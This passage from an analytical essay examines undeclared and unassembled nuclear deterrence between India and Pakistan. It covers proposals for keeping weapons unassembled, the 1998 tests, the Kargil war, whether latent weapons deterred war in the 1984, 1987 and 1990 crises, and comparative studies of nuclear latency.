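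K. Subrahmanyam opposed assembling nuclear weapons, keeping them on alert or placing them near the front, though he wanted India to be able to deploy them if necessary. In *The Emerging Environment*, he presents the nuclear option as insurance against China and political blackmail. He saw no advantage in negotiating away Pakistan's small arsenal, which he thought had made the subcontinent more stable. He favoured a mutual promise with Pakistan not to use nuclear weapons first, which India had offered and Pakistan had not accepted. He would support a ban on nuclear weapons only if it applied to every country, like the treaty on chemical weapons.

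Subrahmanyam also wrote in this mid-1990s essay that there had been no reports of India militarising its nuclear capability. By his own later account, officials had already told him about India's bomb, so his wording was accurate but evasive. A Pakistani reader would have been unwise to rely on such essays to learn what India had.

General Sundarji gave the clearest account of how an unassembled force might survive an attack. An enemy would be looking for "parts of many needles in many haystacks", which India could bring together within hours to days at other hiding places. In his chapter for the same volume, Sundarji argued that no Chinese planner could be sure of finding them all, and that China had no quarrel with India worth losing a city or two. But he seems to have regarded such a force as an acceptable minimum, and he was more confident in missiles that India could move by rail among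 dummies.

Sundarji would have accepted a limit on the number of potential bombs. India and Pakistan could stop nuclear tests and the production of weapons material if all other countries did too, under inspections that applied equally to everyone. They would keep what they had already made and remain able to use it at short notice.

| Author | What the country would keep | Time to a usable weapon | Verification | What it should deter |
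|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkovich | Material and know-how; no assembled weapons or deployed ballistic missiles | Short; in practice nobody knew whether days or months | Agreed between India and Pakistan | Attack by a nuclear-capable enemy |
| Singh | Warheads in pieces or apart from aircraft and missiles | A "defined time-frame" | None needed | Nuclear coercion of India |
| Subrahmanyam | Weapons neither assembled, on alert nor near the front | Unspecified | Only under a global ban | Chinese threats and nuclear blackmail |
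| Sundarji | Scattered components, with some missiles deployed | Hours to days | Universal inspection of material production | Nuclear blackmail, and first use of nuclear or chemical weapons |

Perkovich and Sundarji probably could not have agreed on missiles. Perkovich wanted both countries to leave ballistic missiles undeployed. Sundarji said India would never accept this for the short-range Prithvi, which also had conventional warheads for use against tanks. He was willing to discuss leaving the longer-range Agni undeployed, but not to stop developing it, because the only part of China that Indian fighter-bombers could reach was Tibet, while the Agni could reach much of the rest. Perkovich's limits would have been easiest to verify for missiles, which are large and have to leave their storage sites before use, but India was least likely to accept limits on them.

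### The expected benefits

Supporters of keeping weapons unassembled expect fewer accidents. If the core is in one building and the explosives are in another, dropping a crate or misreading an order cannot cause a nuclear explosion. A thief would have to rob both buildings to get a complete weapon. Ghoshal adds that the owner can rely less on electronic locks and other controls that new nuclear powers may find hard to build.

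The delay before use is also supposed to help in a crisis. Singh called it a "fire-break", which would give an adversary time to consider what India might do next. In *Critical Appraisal of Recessed Deterrence in South Asia*, Shahid (2023) similarly argues, from a Pakistani point of view, that leaders who need time to prepare a weapon also have time to change their minds, and that Pakistan has less reason to assemble its weapons if India keeps its own unassembled.

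An attacker would also find it harder to destroy a force that stores its warheads far from its missiles. In 2011 Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf doubted that even the United States could destroy Pakistan's weapons, because they were kept apart in this way. But a government that stores its weapons like this has to keep the locations secret, so it could hardly let inspectors visit all of them.

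Keeping its weapons unassembled also meant that India did not have to pay for bases on permanent alert, and that its civilian leaders did not have to hand bombs to the army. India could still tell foreign governments that it had shown restraint. Tellis saw this as a deliberate choice that gave India some of the deterrent value of nuclear weapons without most of the burdens and risks of deploying them. But India and Pakistan already had most of these benefits without a treaty, which removed much of their incentive to negotiate one.

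### The objections

The most serious danger was a race to assemble the bombs. Suppose Pakistan could finish its bombs in one day and India needed ten. If both started at the same time, Pakistan would have a usable weapon nine days before India. Each government would therefore have a reason to start early, and the other might mistake this precaution for preparation to attack. Carranza (1999), in *An Impossible Game*, quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver, who argues that unassembled deterrence is easy to maintain when war is unlikely, but that as war approaches, "the pressures to assure retaliation will mount".

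Scattering the components, as Sundarji proposed, partly resolves this objection, because a country gains little by assembling first if it still cannot find the other side's parts. But parts stored in more places take longer to collect, and more trucks have to move. Such movements can be alarming, as reports of a Pakistani convoy were in 1990, even though nobody outside Pakistan knew what the trucks carried. McGeorge Bundy, the American official who coined the term "existential deterrence", had been thinking of very large forces that could survive any attack. His idea is much harder to apply to a few sets of components that a government might have to assemble under fire.

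Neither country could be sure its designs worked well. Pakistan had never tested a bomb. India had tested one in 1974, but Tellis judges that the explosion was weaker than the scientists claimed. A low yield mattered less for deterring Pakistan, since even a poor bomb could devastate a city. Sundarji thought yields of 10 to 20 kilotons, roughly those of the bombs dropped on Japan, were enough to deter China as well. Scientists who wanted smaller and more powerful warheads were unlikely to accept that. Any settlement that also banned testing would have left their doubts unresolved.

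Hidden stocks were another problem. Munir Ahmad Khan, who ran Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission until 1991, estimated in his chapter for the 1995 volume that India had 500 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium outside international inspection, enough for 60 to 100 weapons. He had an interest in making India's stock look large, but even a five per cent error in such an estimate would have allowed India to hide enough plutonium for about three bombs.

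Perkovich's plan avoided part of this difficulty by letting both countries keep their material. Inspectors would instead have had to confirm that nobody had assembled a bomb, which they could not do by weighing plutonium. A ban on assembly also would not have limited the number of bombs a country could make later. According to Shahid's summary, Tellis thought that India could stop building weapons under a recessed deterrent but keep producing the material for them. Its potential arsenal would then grow every year.

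Critics also worried about who would control the weapons in a crisis. Jordan Seng, an American scholar cited by Carranza, argued that leaders of a small nuclear power could supervise their weapons with a few telephone calls. Sceptics replied that many such countries had unreliable telephones. Munir Ahmad Khan, who had inside knowledge of Pakistan's programme, thought that neither India nor Pakistan had a sound command system.

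One story suggests that India was better prepared than this. According to Kampani, V. S. Arunachalam, the former head of India's defence research organisation, told the Harvard scholar Stephen Rosen that a commander had sealed instructions in a safe, which he would open and follow step by step if a nuclear attack destroyed Delhi. Arunachalam later denied saying this. Kampani's later interviews found no evidence of such instructions in the spring of 1990, so India may have written them afterwards, if they existed at all.

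China was the hardest problem for any agreement confined to India and Pakistan. Pakistan had proposed a nuclear-free zone, mutual inspections, a bilateral test ban and joint signature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India rejected them all on the grounds that they left out China. Carranza points out that Pakistan risked nothing by making these offers, because it knew India would refuse. In 1993 India accepted in principle a nine-nation conference that would include China, but according to Munir Ahmad Khan it then changed its mind.

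Perkovich's proposal also came too late to preserve the situation it described, because Rajiv Gandhi had already ordered India's scientists to turn their device into a weapon. Kampani therefore concluded in 1998 that neither recessed nor non-weaponized deterrence had described India's real policy, which was to build a small arsenal in secret. If Kampani's later research is right, India was still trying to make its bomb deliverable when Perkovich's article appeared. India's government would have had to disclose that work to inspectors and stop it to accept Perkovich's settlement.

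### From the halted test of 1995 to May 1998

Prime Minister Narasimha Rao authorised a nuclear test in the winter of 1995. American satellites detected the preparations and the story reached the press. India denied the story and did not test. Pakistan's leaders reviewed their policy and promised an "appropriate response" if India tested. Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist BJP, who led a government for 13 days in 1996, also ordered tests and then withdrew the order, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Perkovich's history of the Indian bomb. Scientists also pressed the next governments, including I. K. Gujral's in 1997, to test.

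International treaties had made it riskier for India to delay a second nuclear test. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, which made the division between the five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else permanent. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the following year. India had been able to postpone a second test for two decades because a later government could always carry it out. If the ban took hold, India might have to rely permanently on designs that its own scientists did not fully trust, and it refused to sign.

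Missiles added to the pressure for a test. India flew the Agni three times between 1989 and 1994, and two of the flights succeeded. According to Kampani, the missile carried a dummy warhead that survived re-entry. The Agni needed a much more compact bomb than the 1974 device. Pakistan's early missiles had been failures, but in April 1998 it tested the Ghauri, which it had acquired from North Korea. With a range of about 1,250 kilometres, the Ghauri could reach much more of India.

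By then Vajpayee was prime minister again. The BJP had promised voters that it would review India's defences and reconsider nuclear policy. Instead, soon after taking office in March, a few of its leaders decided to test without holding the review or consulting other parties. Cohen (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict in South Asia*, puts their number at four or five men. India carried out five underground explosions on 11 and 13 May and declared itself a nuclear power. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

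### Why India tested

Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that India's security was getting worse. Clary (2023), in *Twenty-Five Years of Overt Nuclear India*, summarises the letter: China was an open nuclear power on India's border, it had helped Pakistan become a secret one, and both had attacked India in the past. All of this had already been true before 1998.

Kampani argues that India's position had been stable or improving. India and China had agreed to set their border dispute aside, and India had been able to withdraw some mountain divisions. In 1996, China's president had advised Pakistan to settle Kashmir with India directly. The two prime ministers before Vajpayee said there were no threats to national security when their coalition left office. In Kampani's view, the secret arsenal already protected India against a nuclear threat, so security could not explain why India suddenly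 needed to test.

The last step of this argument is less convincing than the rest. A government can want to know whether its bombs work even if its enemies have become no more dangerous. Tellis takes this view, tracing the tests to the disappointing explosion of 1974, and then to the loss of India's Soviet protector, Pakistan's new capability and the growth of China. These are good reasons for India to have wanted a test at some point in the 1990s, but they do not explain why Rao gave up in 1995 and Vajpayee went ahead three years later.

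Kampani looks to domestic politics for the answer. He thinks the BJP saw the bomb as a way to build a stronger state and overcome memories of colonial rule. The party also needed something to set it apart from its rivals, since it had probably won as many votes as it could from Hindu nationalism alone. He may be right, but Rao, who belonged to the Congress party, had authorised a test without any of these beliefs, so an Indian government could want a test without sharing the BJP's ideology. That ideology probably made Vajpayee more willing to accept sanctions, which fits Tellis's description of his government as more tolerant of risk.

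The scientists had wanted another test for much longer. Fair, an American specialist on South Asia, emphasises the pressure they put on successive prime ministers because the 1974 test had been inadequate. They also stood to gain money and prestige. They both designed the weapons and advised the prime minister on whether they worked, so few people in government could contradict them. But prime ministers had been turning them down since at least the early 1980s, when a planned test did not take place. The scientists' influence helps explain why testing kept being proposed and why India could test within weeks of the BJP taking office, but not why a prime minister finally agreed.

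Ganguly's *Slouching toward Pokhran II* (1999) adds the desire for international prestige to the usual explanations. *A State of Recess*, Outlook India's review of Tellis's book, describes prestige as an undeniable factor and notes that Indian strategists had long complained of "nuclear apartheid". This resentment probably grew when the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent, but it too long predated the Vajpayee government.

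The best explanation combines these pressures. India had an unproven weapon and scientists who wanted to test it, and a treaty might soon make testing impossible. Earlier prime ministers had felt the same pressures but decided that the foreign reaction would do too much harm, a risk that the new leaders of 1998 judged acceptable. The Ghauri missile test gave them a convenient occasion, but they would probably have found another, since India had come close to a nuclear test before the missile existed.

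Pakistan's decision to test is easier to explain, because its government had said for years that its programme was a response to India's. Carranza argues that by refusing to test, Pakistan could have shown that its disarmament proposals were sincere and left India to face the criticism alone. But Pakistan's leaders would then have had to rely on an untested bomb against a neighbour that had just tested several.

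### Kargil, 1999

In February 1999 Vajpayee travelled to Lahore to meet Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. They promised to continue their moratoriums on nuclear testing, announce missile tests in advance and tell each other about any nuclear accident. They did not agree to keep their weapons unassembled.

Pakistani soldiers had been preparing to cross the Line of Control near Kargil, in northern Kashmir. Sood writes that the preparations had begun before that winter. In the spring the soldiers occupied heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet on the Indian side, from which they could threaten the road that supplied Indian troops in Ladakh. Pakistan at first claimed they were Kashmiri militants. India drove them out by attacking uphill with infantry and using its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. The fighting ended on 26 July.

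Declared weapons did not prevent a limited war a year after the tests. Sood thinks they may have encouraged it, because Pakistan's generals expected the bomb to protect them from a full Indian reply and bring in foreign powers to restrain India. In an article finished just before the fighting began, Carranza warned that nuclear weapons could encourage risk-taking in Kashmir. India's restraint may have reflected fear of escalation, but it also helped India win foreign sympathy, so the order to its pilots does not prove that the bomb deterred India.

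However, Kargil is a poor comparison between secret and open deterrence. Pakistan had already been supporting militants in Kashmir when both programmes were undeclared. India's weapons were public by 1999, but its air force still had no instructions for using them. The war shows that announcing and testing bombs was not enough to stop an incursion by a few battalions, but it shows little about whether better-organised forces would have stopped it.

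Ghoshal and Shahid draw a more favourable lesson from Kargil, arguing that both countries had time to calm the conflict because neither had weapons ready to fire. This is possible, but it would be more persuasive with evidence that one of the governments had considered a nuclear attack and used the time to think again. The contact between the two prime ministers and their senior officers throughout the fighting, or the Indian government's choice to limit its air campaign, could explain the restraint equally well.

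### How the weapons are stored today

The tests ended the denials, but the weapons' components were still kept apart. Frontline's *A nuclear neighbourhood* (2002), another review of Tellis's book, quotes his description of an Indian force in which different custodians look after different parts. Tellis expected civilians to keep control of the warhead components and the armed forces to receive complete weapons only in an emergency. India would be able to retaliate within hours to weeks. He predicted an "arms crawl" rather than an arms race, and advised the United States to encourage arsenals that were small, hidden and slow to use.

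In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) find that both countries still keep a recessed deterrent and would need several preparatory steps before they could use it. They found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun those steps in the crises of 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 or 2025. In May 2002 there were reports of unusual activity at Pakistani nuclear sites, and Pakistan tested three types of missile within four days. Yusuf and Zeb regard such tests as "noise" meant to worry India and the United States, not as preparation for an attack. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he probably knew a good deal about its nuclear practice, but he also had an interest in presenting Pakistan as responsible.

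Clary sees signs that India can now ready at least some of its newer weapons faster, and with less chance of anyone noticing, than in the years after the tests. According to Sood, India is developing sealed canisters for its mobile missiles to make them faster to deploy. Shahid reports a claim by India's Strategic Forces Command that part of the force could be ready within minutes or even seconds. That goes well beyond what Clary and Sood describe, and a command responsible for deterring Pakistan has reason to exaggerate its speed.

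Submarines are the clearest exception to separate storage. India commissioned its second nuclear-armed submarine in August 2024. The Indian analyst W. P. S. Sidhu, whom Ghoshal cites, considers it nearly impossible for a crew to fit warheads to missiles during a patrol, so a submarine that left port without complete weapons would be of little use as a deterrent. India may still store most of its warheads separately on land, but any submarine on a deterrent patrol almost certainly carries assembled weapons.

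## Did undeclared weapons deter? The crises compared

India did not attack Pakistan in 1984, 1987 or 1990, and each time some people later credited Pakistan's undeclared bomb. That claim holds only if Indian leaders believed that Pakistan had a usable weapon, received a threat before they decided, and chose not to attack because of it.

| Question | 1984 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did India believe that Pakistan had a usable weapon? | Probably not; advisers apparently spoke only of material for weapons | Doubtful, though Reagan had reportedly told Gandhi that Pakistan had a bomb | Divided; ministers seem to have worried more than officials |
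| Did a nuclear threat reach India before it decided? | No; the reported warning concerned an ordinary air raid on Trombay | Possibly, from Noorani, at an unknown date; Khan's came after India had agreed to talk | Perhaps, in Yaqub Khan's ambiguous words; Gates's warning came late |
| Did India choose differently because of it? | No evidence; fear for its own reactors explains more | No evidence; nobody has shown that India meant to attack | Possible, but nobody has produced a plan that the cabinet approved and then dropped |

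No column has a firm yes in every row. The evidence in the first row gets stronger as Pakistan's programme advances, as one would expect if India's fears were real, but the evidence in the third hardly changes. In every case, there is no evidence that India decided to attack and then reversed the decision.

### The case for deterrence

Devin Hagerty has made the main scholarly case that undeclared weapons deterred war in 1990. He argues that each government knew the other could build nuclear weapons, and that both avoided war because any fighting might have become nuclear. In his article *Nuclear deterrence in South Asia*, published in the winter of 1995–96, he counts only two preventive attacks on nuclear facilities up to then, Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 and the American-led air war against Iraq in 1991, and says that neither attacker feared nuclear retaliation. No nuclear-armed state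 had chosen to strike first where such retaliation was possible.

Hagerty admits that the number of cases is small. The Iraqi case is also less clear than it looks, because the coalition's commander worried that Iraq might have a bomb. And the comparison offers little evidence about the attack India was most likely to make in 1990, a conventional raid on guerrilla camps.

Hagerty also holds, like *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, that a nuclear programme can itself be a warning. On that view, the test in the second row of the table is too strict because India already knew about Kahuta, though the third row would still be empty.

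In *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, the political scientist Sumit Ganguly (2008) argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons deterred India from crossing the Line of Control in 1999 and from invading in 2001–02. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out two other explanations. He thinks a government that had just defied international opinion by testing nuclear weapons would not have held back to protect its reputation, and that American intervention does not explain its restraint either. But both crises came after the 1998 tests, when nobody doubted that Pakistan had the bomb. *Brasstacks and Beyond*, which Ganguly had co-written earlier, concluded that nuclear weapons were not a real issue in 1987.

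Retired Indian officials have gone further. Subrahmanyam and Sundarji both credited the bomb with restraining India in 1990. Sundarji also suspected that many of the three earlier wars would not have happened if both countries had possessed their later nuclear capability from 1947. Chari and colleagues report that an unnamed senior Indian general said Pakistan's bomb had made the old plan of cutting the country in two with tanks "a thing of the past".

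Belief in nuclear deterrence is more settled in Pakistan. Pakistanis have argued that the bomb deterred India in 1984, 1987, 1990 and 1999. General Beg thought the secrecy itself helped. People kept saying that Pakistan had the bomb and Pakistan kept denying it, and he called the resulting uncertainty "a meaningful deterrent".

### The case against

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, doubts that the logic of the situation is enough to ensure deterrence, because large organisations have to carry it out. In Carranza's summary, Sagan argues that armed forces have fixed routines and their own interests, so they may fail to protect a small arsenal because the money would come out of other budgets. Many new nuclear states also lack firm civilian control of the military. Those that have it may still let local commanders fire the weapons, in case an attack kills the leadership, which makes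 unauthorised use more likely.

South Asia before 1998 fits Sagan's argument only in part. India's civilian leaders controlled the bomb so tightly that the air force had no orders for using it, almost the reverse of what he feared. His emphasis on organisations is more useful for explaining the conventional military side of the crises. In 1987 Indian intelligence lost track of a Pakistani division and officers on both sides ignored the hotline, so leaders who wanted to avoid war were relying on services that misinformed them.

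Carranza reports that pessimists see Brasstacks as a crisis that could have become nuclear. If neither country could deliver a bomb reliably at the time, the danger was smaller than they suppose. But that would also weaken the optimists' case for deterrence, since Indian planners would have had less reason to fear Pakistan's bomb.

Chari and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They interviewed people from all three governments and found that in 1990 neither India nor Pakistan expected a surprise nuclear attack from the other. Such an attack would have required scientists to promise that a crude device would be safe for the crew to handle, arm itself after take-off and explode properly over the target. Each country's armed forces also doubted that the other had an operational weapon, though neither could be sure. Chari and colleagues therefore count nuclear capability as only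 one of four restraints on war in 1990.

### Later claims and their authors

Most of the testimony that deterrence worked dates from after the crises. Between 1987 and 1990, Pakistani leaders did speak of mutual deterrence while denying that they had a bomb. But according to Chari and colleagues, few Indian analysts publicly accepted before 1990 that nuclear capabilities would prevent a war. Opinion changed with the Kashmir crisis, and Subrahmanyam's comparison with 1965 appeared three years after that crisis.

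He and Sundarji wanted India to have nuclear weapons. If a few unassembled Pakistani bombs had restrained India, a few Indian ones could presumably restrain China, so the lesson they drew from 1990 supported the policy they already favoured. Beg had commanded the army that controlled Pakistan's programme. The Pakistani list of successes also includes 1984, when the country probably lacked the uranium for a bomb, so people who claim that success may be assuming that the bomb prevented every war that did not happen.

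Beg has also said that Pakistanis were not even thinking of war in 1990 and that the Americans exaggerated the danger. This is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because if India had no intention of attacking, there was no attack for the bomb to prevent. He could reply that deterrence worked so well that nobody considered war, but no evidence could count against that.

The denials deserve suspicion too. An Indian official who managed the 1990 crisis would be reluctant to admit that Pakistan had frightened his government. The American diplomats who doubt that there was a nuclear alert tend to give their own embassies much of the credit for keeping the peace.

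Evidence from the time is better, but little exists beyond V. P. Singh's question to his air force and Sundarji's public remark about Pakistan's capability. Both support a "yes" for 1990 in the first row of the table, but neither shows what India would have done if it had been sure Pakistan had no bomb.

### Other reasons for peace

The optimists' simplest argument, that India and Pakistan fought three wars before they had nuclear capabilities and none in the crises afterwards, is weaker than it sounds. Three wars in 24 years is an average of one every eight years. If wars had kept breaking out at random at that rate, there would still have been about a one in six chance of no war in the 14 years from 1984 to 1998. The peace looks much more remarkable if it is counted from the end of 1971, but Pakistan could not have built a bomb during the first half of that period. The two countries had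 also gone more than 16 years without a war between 1949 and 1965.

The conventional balance might also explain India's restraint, though it is a weak explanation for 1987. India had an enormous army in Rajasthan that winter, and American attachés expected it to win a war quickly. If India had only been waiting for military superiority, this was the time to attack. The balance matters more in 1984, if one counts Pakistan's ability to bomb Indian reactors, and in 1990, when India's supply lines ran through two rebellious states. Chari and colleagues observe that armies rarely win wars where the local people are hostile.

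American diplomacy, by contrast, was marginal in 1987 and more important in 1990, when the embassies told each government that the other was not about to invade. Chari and colleagues think this early work did more than the Gates mission. The White House sent Gates because it feared a nuclear war, and it might have done much less if neither country had had a nuclear programme. Some of the effect of American diplomacy in 1990 may therefore have been an indirect effect of the bomb.

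The remaining possibility, that India did not want a war, fits all three crises and does not depend on secret plans or missing documents. Besides their political and financial troubles, Indian leaders in 1990 had no assurance of foreign support as the Cold War ended, and they were trying to attract investors. Chari and colleagues warn against relying too much on the economic motive, because economic concerns did not stop Pakistan from starting the Kargil war nine years later.

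Fear of the bomb could itself have been a reason for India not to want a war, and Sundarji says it was. But India was also reluctant in 1984 and 1987, when it had less reason to fear a Pakistani bomb, which suggests that it would have been reluctant in 1990 even without that fear. Nuclear fear probably reinforced a decision that Singh's government would have made anyway. It may have mattered most for the limited option of raiding the camps, which had real political support.

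### When an uncertain weapon is enough

A weapon that may not exist can still deter if the attacker's expected nuclear loss is greater than its gain. With *p* for the chance that a usable weapon exists, *q* for the chance that the defender would use it, *D* for the damage and *G* for the net gain from a conventional attack, the condition is

*p* × *q* × *D* > *G*.

Suppose *G* is 6, *D* is 500 and *q* is 0.05, so the defender would use its weapon in one attack out of twenty. These numbers are illustrative, and no one in the Indian government is known to have estimated them.

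| Chance that the weapon exists (*p*) | Expected nuclear loss | Result of attacking, after the gain of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | Gain of 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | Loss of 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | Loss of 16.5 |

The possible weapon deters the attack if the chance that the defender has a bomb is above 6 ÷ (0.05 × 500), or 0.24. A chance of 0.3 is therefore enough to deter, but 0.1 is not. An attacker can think the defender probably has no bomb and still be wise not to attack.

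With the same figures, an attacker that expects *p* to rise can have reason to attack early. It would gain 3.5 by attacking while *p* is 0.1, but lose 16.5 if it waited until *p* reached 0.9 and then attacked.

Even at 0.3, where attacking looks like a mistake, waiting may be worse. Suppose the attacker expects a war sooner or later and believes that striking now would remove the danger for good. Striking now means a loss of 1.5, while waiting means an expected loss of 16.5 multiplied by the chance of a later war. Attacking is therefore better if that chance is greater than 1.5 ÷ 16.5, or about 9 per cent. If the strike has only an even chance of ending the danger, the threshold doubles to about 18 per cent. Neither figure would be an unreasonable estimate of the chance of war for a country that had already fought its neighbour three times.

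A nuclear programme is most dangerous to its owner while the enemy thinks the bomb is probably unfinished but certain to be completed. India was in roughly that enemy's position in the early 1980s, when American analysts warned that a raid on Kahuta would be useful only if it came early. India's position was not unusual, since a database compiled by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps lists 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an enemy's nuclear plants.

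The formula also shows why peace is poor evidence of deterrence. If India expected to gain nothing from a war, *G* was zero or less, and India would not have started one whatever it believed about *p*.

### Why both armed and unarmed states stay silent

The calculation takes *p* as given, but the defender can influence it. In 2008 the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström published a formal model of the defender's choice. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the model shows that a state without weapons has reason to keep its capabilities ambiguous to deter an attack, and so does a state with weapons.

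The illustrative figures above show the reasoning in a much simpler form than the original. Suppose India thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Pakistan has a bomb, and Pakistan can either admit inspectors or refuse them. An unarmed Pakistan refuses, because inspections would reduce India's estimate, *p*, to zero, and India could then gain 6 by attacking. An armed Pakistan also refuses, because proving that it has a bomb would end American aid, and a 0.3 chance is already enough to protect it. Since Pakistan refuses either way, India learns nothing from the refusal, and its estimate stays at 0.3.

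The arrangement stops working if India puts the probability that Pakistan has a bomb below 0.24. Silence then doesn't protect Pakistan, whether or not it is armed, and an armed Pakistan has a reason to reveal its bomb even if it loses the aid. This would explain why some Pakistani officers might have wanted A. Q. Khan to hint at the bomb to the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar. Nayar had taunted Khan that Pakistan could not make one, and silence would have been dangerous for Pakistan if India believed that.

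Doubt about whether a state has nuclear weapons can therefore deter to some extent, even if the state has none. Inspections remove that doubt, which leaves an unarmed state less protected and may give it a reason to build a weapon. Pakistan's offer of mutual inspections does not contradict this, because Pakistan expected India to refuse.

Pakistan's main practical problem was that it had two audiences, which a model with one opponent leaves out. It needed India to think it fairly likely that Pakistan had a bomb, and it needed the American president to be able to sign a statement that it had none. The legal definition of possession made this possible for a while, because a country one component short of a bomb did not legally possess one but could still look dangerous to India.

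### Weapons meant to bring in a patron

The political scientist Vipin Narang calls Pakistan's posture before 1998 "catalytic", because its undeclared weapons were meant to signal to a third party, the United States, and make it step in. Such a posture can work with few weapons and no reliable way to deliver them, provided that the patron badly wants to prevent a nuclear war and has some influence over the opponent. Even if the bomb does not raise India's expected nuclear loss, it can deter by reducing *G*, because an attack that angers Washington is worth less to India.

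This account fits the 1990 crisis best. If Pakistan staged its nuclear preparations, or made real ones conspicuous, it got an American envoy within weeks, though he gave Pakistan a harsher message than India. The account also explains why Pakistan might have made so little effort to let India see the preparations. It fits 1987 badly, since Khan's interview caused trouble over aid and did not bring American help.

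Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, describes a related limit on countries that threaten to build a bomb to win concessions from Washington. They do best with a capability that is neither too small nor too large. With too little, they have nothing to bargain with. If Pakistan was ever in the middle of that range, it was probably in the early 1980s, when the promise of American arms was supposed to make a bomb unnecessary. By 1990 its program had advanced too far for it to offer the United States a Pakistan without nuclear cores.

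Pakistan's later behaviour makes Narang's account more plausible. Yusuf and Zeb find that in the stand-off of 2001–02 Pakistan addressed its messages first to the international community, mainly the United States, then to India and last to its own people. It reminded Washington that troops facing India could not help with the American campaign in Afghanistan. India was also courting the Americans, so Yusuf and Zeb describe the crisis as a competition for American support. Both countries were declared nuclear powers by then, and Pakistan may not have behaved the same way in the 1980s. But appealing to Washington would have been at least as attractive to a country that could not admit to having the bomb.

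### Insurgency behind a nuclear shield

A bomb that prevents a large war may make smaller-scale violence less risky for those who start it. In a study of the Pakistani army that covered its doctrine up to 1984, Stephen Cohen suggested that nuclear weapons might allow a bold Pakistani leadership to seize Kashmir while India was in disarray. Indian intelligence officers questioned him about the passage, and Indian strategists later quoted it as proof of Pakistan's intentions. They left out the next sentence, in which he wrote that Pakistani analysts feared India would do the same to a weak Pakistan.

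If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a conventional one. The strategist Glenn Snyder proposed this idea, known as the stability–instability paradox, in the 1960s for the United States and the Soviet Union. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, use Robert Powell's model to work out when the paradox should occur. In the model, a state that attacks with more force is more likely to win a limited war but also more likely to set off a nuclear one. This trade-off suits a country that is weaker than its opponent but cares more about the dispute, because it can attack on a small scale and the opponent hesitates to reply with full strength. Powell thinks this describes Pakistan and India over Kashmir.

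The risk of nuclear use should also depend on the size of the Indian response. An armoured advance on Lahore would threaten Pakistan's survival, so *q* might be the 0.05 assumed earlier. A raid on a few camps would not, so *q* might be 0.005. With *p* at 0.3, the expected nuclear loss from the raid would be only 0.75, and India would go ahead if it valued destroying the camps at more than that. Fear of nuclear use could therefore more easily explain why India did not invade in 1990 than why it did not raid the camps, unless Indian leaders thought a raid would lead to an invasion.

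There is little evidence that the bomb caused Pakistan to support the militants. Chari and colleagues found no evidence that it contributed to the original uprising in Kashmir, but they leave open whether it gave Pakistani leaders the confidence to expand the conflict once it had begun. Pakistan had sent infiltrators into Kashmir in 1965, before it had the bomb, so it did not need one to take that risk.

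The political scientist Paul Kapur thinks that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan. He cites Benazir Bhutto's remark that Pakistan's nuclear capability would deter a future war because a conventional war "could turn nuclear". Bailo and Goldsmith object that this is evidence of a belief in deterrence, not of Pakistan feeling bolder. They are also critical of the optimists' case. Kapur attributes India's restraint at Kargil to its wish for foreign sympathy, while Ganguly attributes it to fear of the bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to decide between these explanations on the available evidence.

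They instead used a statistical method called synthetic control. Measuring the effect of nuclear weapons on a rivalry requires knowing how much the two countries would have fought without them, and no other pair of countries is similar enough to India and Pakistan to serve as a comparison, so they built an artificial one. They scored conflict between each pair of countries from 0 to 6 according to its hostility and deaths, and averaged the scores over five years. For each rivalry, they then took between 17 and 27 pairs with a similar history of conflict and weighted them so that the combination matched the real rivalry as closely as possible in the years before both sides had nuclear weapons. Any later gap between the combination and the real rivalry is the estimated effect of the weapons.

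The study treats India and Pakistan as a nuclear pair from 1990. As the paradox predicts, conflict between them was then worse than in an artificial comparison built from other countries' histories. The study found no such effect for China and India or for North Korea and the United States. The result for India and Pakistan is suggestive, but the uprising in Kashmir began just before 1990, and this method cannot easily separate its effects from those of the bomb. The years studied after 1990 also run to 2010, so more than half of them come after the 1998 tests.

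Pakistani officers seem to have been more certain of India's nuclear weapons than Indian officials were of Pakistan's. If Beg already believed his high figures for India's arsenal in 1990, that belief did not stop the army he commanded from training men to fight in Kashmir. India's undeclared arsenal evidently did little to discourage this kind of conflict, even when Pakistan overestimated the arsenal's size.

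### Evidence from other countries

Three crises between the same two countries are too few to show what undeclared capabilities usually do. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) looked for a general pattern. They counted a country as latent if it had enrichment or reprocessing plants, and compared latency with outcomes in military disputes and international bargaining. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and that Iran would therefore gain little from the enrichment plants that the 2015 nuclear agreement let it keep.

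Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, reaches a more favourable conclusion by separating countries by their aims. He and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. In one test, he examined pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 to see whether their foreign policies, as measured by votes at the United Nations, became more alike after one of them acquired such a plant. He matched these pairs with similar ones in which neither country had acquired one, and compared the changes in both groups.

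The result depended on whether the country with the new plant was racing to build a bomb. If it was keeping its options open instead, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar over at least the next six years. If it was racing, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Latent states that showed restraint also had fewer international crises. Those that raced deterred their enemies much less reliably, and faced a significant risk of preventive attack and an arms race. This could explain much of the disagreement with Mehta and Whitlark, since an average over both groups would hide the benefits to the restrained states.

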